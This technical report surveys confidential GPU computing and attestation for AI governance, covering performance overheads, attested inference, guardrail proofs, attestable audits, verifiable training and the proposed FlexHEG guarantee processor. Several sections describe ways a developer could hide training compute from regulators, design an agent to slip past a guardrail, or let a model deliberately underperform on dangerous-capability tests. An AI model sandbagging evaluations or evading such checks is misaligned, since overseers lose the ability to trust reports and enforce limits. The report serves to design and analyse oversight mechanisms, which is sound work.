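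The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this feature, so data going to another server must take the slow encrypted path through the main processor at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a training run.

The same restriction could affect the guarantee processor. In *Part II*, a technical report on that proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that a device added to an existing server might read the GPU's memory to check its work. They note that confidential mode currently prevents this, but that NVIDIA may have to relax the restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

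### What the protection costs

Measurements of how much confidential mode slows Hopper GPUs vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found that it reduced an H100's throughput by 4 to 8 percent, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that requests took about 21 percent longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

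Output and waiting time are different measures, but serving software may also explain part of the gap. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one server with protection on and off, and found that the overhead could range from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software.

| Workload on B200 GPUs with TDX | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3-8B on standard serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
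| Running Qwen2.5-72B on modified software, various input and output lengths | 1 | 1.2% lower throughput (median), 6.5% at worst |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters, on modified software | 4 | 1.5% lower throughput |
| The same model and software | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% lower throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% longer |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer |
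| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% longer |

NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance with protection enabled. In its tests of Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by a modest 1.0 to 7.5 percent, but the loss exceeded the 2 percent implied by that claim in 12 of the 14 configurations.

The GPU calculates at full speed because it works on unencrypted data. The delays come from moving data and commands. To generate each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45, so:

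`extra time per step = number of submissions × 12.25 microseconds`

vLLM, a widely used serving program, makes about 185 submissions per step, which predicts 2.27 milliseconds of extra time. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at once, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, a difference of 2.28. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests. Programmers can also bundle many commands into one submission. In a test program that imitated a language model, bundling a whole step cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

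The 34 to 39 percent loss with Qwen3-8B came instead from copying tokens back to the processor. The serving program normally copies each new token while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy goes through the staging buffer, and the program waited for it to finish. Moving the copy to a separate worker removed nearly all the delay, but in mid-2026 this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs.

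Copying large amounts of data to the GPU is 15 times slower, at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6, so loading 80 gigabytes of weights takes about 23 seconds instead of 1.6. The delay hardly matters if the weights stay in the GPU's memory for days.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink reduces its bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent. How much this slows a workload depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. When eight GPUs shared every layer of MiniMax-M2.7, they exchanged the most data while processing the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4 percent for 256-token answers but by only about 1 percent for 2,048-token answers. Training slows more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. Better software cannot remove this slowdown, although dividing the work differently can reduce the traffic.

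### Why the GPU's report depends on the processor's

The hospital needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements, and the hospital releases its disk key only if both are correct. Alternatively, the hospital can check the confidential VM's report itself and rely on approved software inside the VM to check the GPU.

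In both cases, the confidential VM has to protect the session keys. The GPU proves its identity to the driver, but the customer has to check that the driver is running in a confidential VM. Suppose a dishonest operator starts the hospital's software in an ordinary VM and connects a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The GPU sets up its encrypted session with the driver and signs a correct report. The operator then uses a stolen Intel key to forge a TDX quote for the hospital's approved software.

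Both reports pass, and the hospital sends its disk key. But the hypervisor can read all the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, including the keys for the GPU session. The operator can read the scans in that memory before the driver encrypts them, or use the keys to decrypt them in the staging buffer. The GPU's report is accurate, so checking it more carefully would not expose the fraud. TEE.fail exploited this weakness.

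An operator may not need a stolen key, because Mior and DDRop can make a real confidential VM report the wrong measurement. Gu and colleagues similarly conclude that compromising the confidential VM undermines the GPU's protection, because the VM holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the GPU.

NVIDIA understates this dependence in its stated goals. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should ensure that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA can encrypt PCIe traffic itself, but the DDR memory is attached to the main processor, so its protection comes from Intel or AMD. Neither company promises protection against an interposer on a running machine.

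### What outsiders have been able to examine

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University independently studied the GPU side. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted calls from its closed software on an H100 with SEV-SNP. They identified six data paths between the confidential VM and the GPU.

On the path for management commands, NVIDIA encrypts the commands but not the records that track the queue. A hostile host can see when the driver sends commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing these records. On another path, the time a transfer takes can reveal its size.

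Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in how the driver erases GPU memory before reuse. The driver signs its erase commands, so the host cannot alter them undetected. But the security processor that carries them out cannot encrypt its replies, and a host could tamper with the signal that the erasure is finished. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed records and hiding the timing differences.

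None of these findings let the researchers read a model's weights or a user's data. However, they could not fully examine how weights and data travel to the GPU, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles the transfer and its main libraries are closed-source. They could see which keys CUDA obtained and when it called encryption functions, but they had to infer how it protected most of the data.

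NVIDIA has published the source code for its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware is closed. NVIDIA also does not document most of the control registers, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether the 1,042 readable ones are harmless. Nor could they establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. This makes little difference to the hospital, which has to trust NVIDIA either way. A government that didn't trust NVIDIA would need to inspect the firmware that takes the measurements, which it currently cannot do.

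## What attestation can prove about AI workloads

A TDX quote or SEV-SNP report has no field for an AI model, and the GPU's report identifies only NVIDIA's firmware. The launch measurement rarely covers the weights either, because they can fill hundreds of gigabytes and normally load later. The usual solution is to launch a small public program in the TEE. The measurement identifies this program, which loads the weights, hashes them, does the work and puts a hash of the results in the report's 64 bytes of workload data.

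The processor's signature covers only the program's identity and those 64 bytes. Somebody has to read the program's source code to know that it ran the weights it hashed.

### This model gave this answer

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that a diagnosis came from the model it licensed. With each diagnosis, the program in the TEE can return a report containing:

`workload data = H(weights hash || prompt || answer)`

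The hospital recomputes this from the scan it sent, the diagnosis it received and the licensed model's published hash. It must still assume that the program is sound, that nobody has extracted the attestation key, and that the published hash belongs to the right model.

The input can also change before it reaches the TEE. In Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications, software outside the TEE removes hidden text, because an applicant could hide instructions to the model in white lettering. The signed record contains hashes of both the original file and the cleaned version, so an auditor can trace what the model received back to what the applicant sent.

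Some companies already run confidential inference. Apple and Meta use attested servers for AI features on phones, and Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the standing instructions. Anthropic published a technical design for confidential inference in June 2025. But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined vendors' documentation from May 2026 and found no confidential inference in Anthropic's or OpenAI's commercial services. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but did not offer attested inference through their main AI services.

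Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning. These signatures let each company's servers recognise reasoning that a customer sends back, but they don't give the customer independent evidence of which weights produced it.

### This guardrail checked this answer

A developer may instead want to prove that a safety check ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. The measured program contains a public guardrail, software that checks the agent's messages and can block unsafe ones. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and everything it sends or receives passes through the measured program. For each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply.

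The team tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that Amazon hosts and whose attestation reports it also signs. When they changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the final response, the user's check failed every time. The guardrail and the agent took 25 to 38 percent longer to run than outside a TEE, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent.

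Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as "proof-of-safety". Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. The private agent is not part of the measurement, so if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest letting developers load only text prompts.

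The tests also relied on outside services to run the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard. The report identifies the code that contacted those services, but the user has to trust that the services ran the right models.

### This model scored this on that test

An AI company may refuse to show an auditor its weights, and the auditor may refuse to show the company the test, since the company could train the model to pass it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the test without revealing the weights to the auditor or the test to the company.

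Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of harmful requests, and an auditor has written 1,000 requests and a program to score the replies. The protocol would run as follows:

1. A TEE starts a public audit program, which creates a key pair and obtains a report containing the public key. The company and the auditor both check this report.

2. The company encrypts its weights so that only the audit program can read them. The auditor does the same with the requests and the scoring code.

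3. The audit program decrypts and hashes all three. It runs the scoring code and the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops them from altering the hashes or the audit program.

4. The scoring code outputs a single score. The audit program obtains a second report, which ties the score to the three hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log.

The second report contains:

`workload data = H(weights hash || test hash || code hash || score)`

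With shortened, invented hashes, the regulator might see this:

| Item | Value in the record | What the regulator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | Only the hash |
| Test set | a94b | The 1,000 requests, supplied by the auditor |
| Scoring code | 3f20 | The source code, supplied by the auditor |
| Score | 968 refusals | The number |

The regulator hashes the requests and the code, combines these hashes with the weights hash and the score, and compares the final hash with the one in the signed report. If the model had refused 948 requests and the company had changed the figure to 968, the hashes would not match. The regulator learns that the model with hash 7c1e passed, without seeing its weights.

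The company could still serve the public a different model from the one audited. To prevent this, the last part of the protocol has the TEE that serves users fetch the audit record and run only weights whose hash matches it. The TEE then signs each answer together with the prompt, the weights hash and the score. Because further training changes the hash, the company needs a new audit after every round.

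### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary virtual machines and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

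| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10 percent, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core machine because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to give the enclave four cores. Most of the expense came from not using a GPU. The enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction matches the cost of an ordinary four-core machine relative to the GPU.) At the enclave's speed, a test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days. The researchers expected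 a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and NVIDIA's later measurements suggest it could be far lower.

A company with a model too large for the audit TEE can have a TEE compress it and sign a record linking the compressed version to the original. This record proves where the compressed version came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, partly because of the lower precision.

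A company could also repeat an audit and publish only the best result. The compressed model's three MMLU scores ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent, which the researchers attribute to randomness in how the model chooses words. A regulator could issue a nonce for each permitted attempt and count any attempt without a published result as a failure. But a signature can't show whether a model deliberately performed badly on a test of dangerous skills.

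The protocol also requires trusting the TEE's vendor, which is Amazon in the prototype. Running the audit on several vendors' TEEs would let each party choose which report to believe. But each additional TEE would receive the weights and the test, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

### This training produced this model

Checking a training run by repeating it would require the company's data and as much computing power as the original run. A signed record made during training avoids the need to repeat it.

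*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, which the security company Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. AICert uses the cloud company's virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the virtual TPM first records hashes of the software that starts the machine. AICert then adds a hash of the training inputs to one register, runs the training program and adds a hash of the finished weights to another. The cloud company supplies a signed quote covering all the registers. Because software can only extend a register, the developer cannot swap in different inputs afterwards without changing the record.

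AICert cannot protect the training from the cloud company, which Mithril Security lists as trusted. This may be acceptable for a small developer renting a server. But a large company training on its own machines would supply the virtual TPM itself, so the record would give a regulator little protection against fraud by that company.

Mithril Security acknowledges that AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and that somebody must examine both independently. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that training used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, but a hash alone cannot show either. AICert also covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and that model may already contain a backdoor or have learned from copyrighted text. When Aguirre and Millet announced AICert, they noted that no third party had audited it and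 that it worked only with data publicly available online.

EQTY Lab (2024) announced Verifiable Compute, a commercial system that uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Its "notary" keeps a signed record of the data and code used at each stage of training and inference. Morrison's talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* demonstrated the system on MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model. A file of linked hashes let an auditor follow the model through training, tuning and testing without seeing the data. Morrison put the overhead at 10 percent of the computing. The record also listed the work's location as North Carolina, but a TDX quote contains no location, so that detail needs separate evidence. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a similar chain of records from data collection to deployment.

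A regulator can estimate the amount of compute from such a record. A common approximation is:

`operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens`

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, well below the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But a signed record of that training run could be accurate and still leave out most of the compute behind the model. Ansari describes a way around compute limits in which a company trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one. A record of the smaller model's training would not include the compute used to train the teacher.

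### No other large training run took place

Attestation proves what a reporting machine did, but it provides no evidence about machines that don't report or about the hours when a reporting machine is silent. This completeness gap matters most for limits on training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of rules based on training compute currently relies on companies' own reports.

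A company could hide a training run of 10^25 operations from a regulator even if every report the regulator received were genuine. Suppose the company has 10,000 GPUs, and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. The run would take about 289,000 GPU-days. If the company declared only 8,000 GPUs, the other 2,000 could finish the run in 145 days. If it declared all 10,000 but stopped reporting for four hours every night, it could finish the run in 174 days using only those hours.

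To rule out such a run, the regulator would need an account of the company's entire computing capacity:

`unexplained compute = total capacity − compute covered by reports`

The regulator would first need a complete list of the company's chips, from sales records, a chip registry or inspections. It would then have to limit the number of hours without reports, because a GPU produces none whether it is idle or running a secret training job. Electricity readings could help tell these apart, but Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

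The company could also train elsewhere. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could split the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. If a company spread the jobs among several cloud providers, each provider might see nothing large enough to report. International agreements face the same problem across borders, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for them.

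### Proving and enforcing

Even a complete set of reports would not stop a company from breaking a rule. Akkus and Rimac (2026) argue that provenance records help hold somebody accountable for a violation but cannot prevent it. EQTY Lab's system includes a "governance gate" that stops an AI system when it fails a required check. The gate can prevent an employee's mistake, but an owner determined to break the rule can run the same job without EQTY Lab's software.

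Attestation can enforce a rule when someone else holds something the hardware's owner needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a demonstration in which one party leases a model to another without letting it read the weights. The borrower runs an SGX enclave on its own premises, and the lender sends the weights only after checking the enclave's attestation report.

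Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the enclave requests permission from the lender's server before answering each query. The enclave stops answering when the borrower has used up its quota or the lender switches off the server. The borrower can replace the enclave's software, but the new software will fail attestation and won't receive the weights.

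The demonstration ran on a third-generation Intel Xeon server, the same type from which WireTap later extracted SGX attestation keys. A borrower with such a key could forge the report and receive the weights in readable form. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the system was not ready for use and that some hardware attacks needed mitigation.

A company that already has its own weights, data and chips needs nothing from a lender. The chips themselves would have to block forbidden jobs to stop the company from running them, which is what the guarantee processor is meant to achieve.

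### Which uses are ready

Ansari published two surveys of governance mechanisms in 2026, one on hardware in April and one on inference in September. Each rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" and speculative.

| What someone wants to establish | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A model ran inside a TEE | Near-term | The main AI services don't offer it |
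| A particular model produced a particular answer | Requires R&D | No production system issues such certificates |
| A model's test score, as its developer reports it | Currently deployable | Customers must trust the developer |
| A model's test score, with a signed attestation | Requires R&D | No major AI service signs its results |
| How a company trained a model | Requires R&D | Nobody has shown it at the scale of the largest models |
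| How much computation a chip performed | Requires R&D | No working prototype resists tampering by the owner |

The first four ratings come from the September survey and the last two from the April one. The April survey also rates TEE attestation of AI workloads in general as "requires R&D", mainly because confidential GPUs could not yet work together. NVIDIA's newer multi-GPU support has weakened that reason, except for the largest training runs.

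In the September survey, "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten years. This estimate seems too pessimistic for signed answers and test scores, because Schnabl's and Jin's teams have already built prototypes. The remaining work is mostly running them on large models and persuading AI companies to offer them. The survey's ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

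Readiness also depends on who might cheat. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inference mechanisms as inadequate, and none as adequate, against a state that runs AI models on its own infrastructure. Ansari rates TEE attestation "partial" because a state might compromise the vendor's keys. Of the verification methods in the April survey, Ansari considers only physical inspection ready to use now, but inspectors cannot watch every data centre continuously.

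## The guarantee processor proposed for AI hardware

A company that owns its AI chips can leave a forbidden training run out of its attestation reports, and the chips do nothing to stop the run. The guarantee processor is a proposed remedy for both problems. This small auxiliary processor would monitor an AI accelerator, check its work against a set of rules, and either sign a statement about the work or stop it. A secure enclosure around the processor and the accelerator would protect them from tampering by their owner.

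The proposal is called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, devised the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an unsigned memo from August 2024, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. The people who set the rules should be able to change them without new hardware. An interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), described a possible architecture the same month.

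ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, which appeared in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses agreements between states.

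The series starts from the problem that a government may hesitate to restrict its own AI companies unless it knows that rival governments are doing the same. An inspector trusted by both sides could examine each country's data centres and report only whether they complied, but Petrie and colleagues think such an inspector would be extremely difficult to find. They want the guarantee processor to do this job by checking the details locally and releasing only the conclusion.

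In Dalrymple's stricter original vision, the chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, send nothing to any authority, and work without anyone keeping a list of their owners. The 2025 series gives up much of this. A chip can't detect malicious intent, so some rules need outside information. Early devices would need physical inspections, and inspectors need to know where the chips are. The series therefore treats enforcement as optional, and an owner could choose to use the hardware just to prove claims to other people.

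### What it observes and what it produces

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data. Each has a weakness, so they suggest combining several. A cheater would then have to falsify all of those consistently.

| Source | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure, and snapshots for a later audit | The owner might falsify readings that travel over PCIe |
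| Instructions | The kind of calculation | Useful only if the accelerator follows them |
| Network traffic | Which accelerators work together | Misses work that stays inside one accelerator |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | The accelerator supplies the figures |
| Power use | The rough type of workload | Gives little detail |

The guarantee processor would turn these observations into signed receipts. Suppose three accelerators contribute 4 × 10^22, 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 operations to a model. Their guarantee processors could combine the three receipts into one for 9 × 10^22 operations, then simplify it to "less than 10^23". A regulator would see only the simplified receipt, which reveals neither the exact total nor how the company divided the work.

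A company could also use receipts to support claims about what it has not done, by showing that the receipts for all its workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues say the guarantee processor could also certify that a chip was idle or offline, so the company could account for hours without work. The regulator would still need a complete list of chips.

If a guarantee processor can check a claim on the device, it can usually enforce the matching rule. For example, it could block any operation that would push a training run over a limit. But it cannot enforce a rule that depends on something the computation doesn't show, such as the user's intent. An AI model searching for flaws in a program does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

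### Why it should be small and open

Accelerators already contain processors that could do some of this work. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 small management cores, some with access to everything on the chip. New firmware could perhaps turn one into a guarantee processor. But the designs are proprietary, so outsiders could not check them.

A dedicated guarantee processor could be much simpler than a GPU because it doesn't have to be fast at training models. Its makers could also publish the whole design without revealing an accelerator company's trade secrets. Outside experts could study the design, then scan randomly chosen chips and compare their circuits with it. Open-source security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, offer a starting point.

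Another option is to run the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Auditors can read the configuration, and the chip's regular structure should make an unexpected circuit easier to spot. The user can also arrange the same logic in many ways, so a manufacturer that wanted to hide a malicious circuit would not know in advance which part of the chip to target.

Buyers could also avoid relying on a single manufacturer. In a lock-step design, several processors run the same instructions and the device compares their outputs. Engineers already use this to catch faults in safety-critical equipment. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking guarantee processors from three manufacturers, so that if one produces a different output, the device can use the output the other two agree on.

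Aarne and Petrie adapt the idea to two rival blocs of countries. Each bloc would supply one processor, and the device would lock unless the outputs matched. A cheat would need matching back doors in both processors to get a false certificate, so a country outside the blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs were not colluding. The second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Either bloc could sabotage a device by making its own processor give wrong outputs. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs.

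### The interlock

A guarantee processor that merely takes readings from an accelerator depends on those readings being honest. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component through which all data must pass to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor controls the interlock's encryption keys and reads its buffer. In outline, a piece of data would pass through it as follows:

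1. Encrypted data arrives from another accelerator. The interlock checks that it came from an approved sender and that nobody altered it, then decrypts it.

2. The guarantee processor reads the attached record of earlier work and updates its own log.

3. The interlock passes the data to the accelerator, which does its calculations.

4. The accelerator returns a result. The guarantee processor checks whether releasing it would break a rule and, if so, holds it back.

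5. Otherwise the interlock attaches the updated record, encrypts the result and sends it to approved recipients.

This arrangement lets the guarantee processor treat the accelerator as a black box. Even if the owner loaded secret firmware onto 10,000 accelerators, the accelerators could not exchange data for an unrecorded training run, because every message would go through an interlock. The design would also work with accelerators from different companies, whose makers would not have to disclose much about them.

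To set up the interlocks' keys before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then gets the recipients' public keys, either from a local table or by requesting permission from an outside authority. An authority that approves these requests could limit how many accelerators work together. The processor creates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each recipient and sends it. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. As a result, an attacker who broke into one recipient could read or forge messages from every sender whose key that recipient held.

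The interlock could sit inside the accelerator's chip, beside it, in its memory or on the network. The closer it is to the chip's calculations, the more data it has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work as a share of an H100's computing power:

`share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)`

Here 75 is roughly the number of operations needed to encrypt and authenticate one byte, and 1.98 × 10^15 is the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can perform each second.

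| Traffic the interlock encrypts | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe connection to the server and network | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink connections to other GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| The GPU's own high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 11% |

Dedicated encryption circuits would probably do this work, so the percentages roughly indicate the extra hardware and power needed, not how much slower the GPU would run.

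Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller (NIC) the most promising place for outsiders to start. This is the card that connects a server to the data centre's network. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. They can also be replaced, as Amazon does by fitting its own cards in racks of NVIDIA GPUs. But large cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and replacing these would be costly.

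A network card also covers less traffic than a full interlock would. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the card. The secure enclosure would therefore have to surround all the GPUs that NVLink connects, and the cards would check only what entered and left the group. The rack's separate connection to storage and the internet would need an interlock too.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

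A company could present one large training run as several small, unrelated ones. To detect this, Petrie and Aarne have the interlocks count every operation that could have influenced a result, wherever it took place.

The operator first switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. The interlock then gives the accelerator a new session number and sets its count to zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the message. The log lists every accelerator whose work could have affected the data, with a separate count for each. The receiving interlock merges the two logs:

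`count for each accelerator = max(own figure, received figure)`

`total = sum of the counts for all accelerators`

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's result | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B finishes its work | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
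| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Accelerators in a real training run exchange results at every step, so this double counting would soon make the total meaningless.

Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. A network card that handles 100 gigabytes a second could send it in 0.3 milliseconds. The log would add little to a message of several gigabytes but a lot to a short one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for whole groups.

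Long messages need an extra rule, because an accelerator may still be calculating the end of a result while the interlock sends the beginning. The log would then be out of date before the message finished. The interlock can add an allowance for this work in advance and halt the message if the accelerator exceeds it. These allowances don't build up over time, because the receiver keeps the highest figure for each accelerator instead of adding the figures together.

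All of this assumes that each interlock can measure how much work its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, instructions or power use, but the first two require some trust in the accelerator. A cruder method that avoids this would be for the guarantee processor to record the most work the accelerator could have done, which is its peak speed multiplied by the time since it was switched on. Idle time would then count against the owner as if it were training.

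### Work hidden in outside data

A company could also save a half-trained model, move it out of the cluster and bring it back labelled as ordinary training data. The new run's count of operations would start from zero, leaving out those already used to train the model.

Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. In the first, the interlock records a hash of all outside data, and an auditor later certifies that the data with this hash was, for example, text written by people. The auditor might check random samples and their sources. In the second, the interlock accepts outside data only if someone can prove it existed some time ago, perhaps because its hash appears in an old public record. Small amounts could enter without either check, but the interlock would keep a running total of them.

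If the rules stop any run at 10^26 operations and require outside data to be at least three months old, a company would need ten runs in sequence to reach 10^27. Petrie and Aarne put the delay at 30 months or more, although the nine waits between ten runs add up to only 27. The company might still decide that the extra computation was worth the wait, but it could not get there quickly. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop several clusters from secretly working on one model at the same time, because they would need to exchange data constantly.

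The same log could expose a company that trained a small model on the outputs of a large, unreleased one. The large model's operations would count towards the small model's total unless the company removed the log from the outputs, in which case they would become outside data and face an audit or a delay. However, when a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the company trains on the best one, the log may leave out the operations that other accelerators performed for the 99 rejected solutions, because those accelerators never sent their results.

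### Checking more than a count

Some rules depend on what kind of work the accelerators do, such as whether a company ran a required safety test. Human auditors could check detailed logs and memory snapshots, but this would reveal secrets and take skilled people a long time. Software could instead classify workloads from their power use and traffic, but a company could adjust a forbidden job until it passed. The hardware's makers could also restrict developers to approved programming tools, which would make many forbidden jobs impossible to write but force developers to change how they work.

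Petrie and Aarne favour a fourth approach for long-term research. The developer's software would declare each mathematical operation and data transfer as it happened, and the guarantee processor would check each declaration. The declarations would form a compute graph, a record of how every piece of data was made. The guarantee processor could examine this graph for signs of forbidden work without showing it to anyone.

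To check the declarations, the guarantee processor would recalculate random samples. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU. If it rechecked one result in 192, chosen at random, a company that falsified 1,000 results would escape with this probability:

`(191/192)^1000 ≈ 0.005`

That is about one chance in 200. But recalculation catches only false results. If the accelerator did all the declared work correctly and some undeclared work in between, every sample would match. The guarantee processor would need readings of memory, power or timing to detect the undeclared work.

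The volume of declarations is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator carries out about 10 operations a second that must be declared, and that each declaration takes up a kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add a gigabyte to the map every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy. The true rate could be far higher, since Asad and Grunseid's measurements imply that a single GPU can receive some 41,000 commands a second. Many of these commands repeat, so compression would help, but the guarantee processors would still have to analyse the map in pieces and share only summaries.

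### Changing the rules

Phones and laptops normally accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. With a guarantee processor, this would let one company, or a government with power over that company, rewrite the rules alone. The FlexHEG proposal instead requires signatures from several parties:

`accept the update if valid signatures from different approved signers ≥ k`

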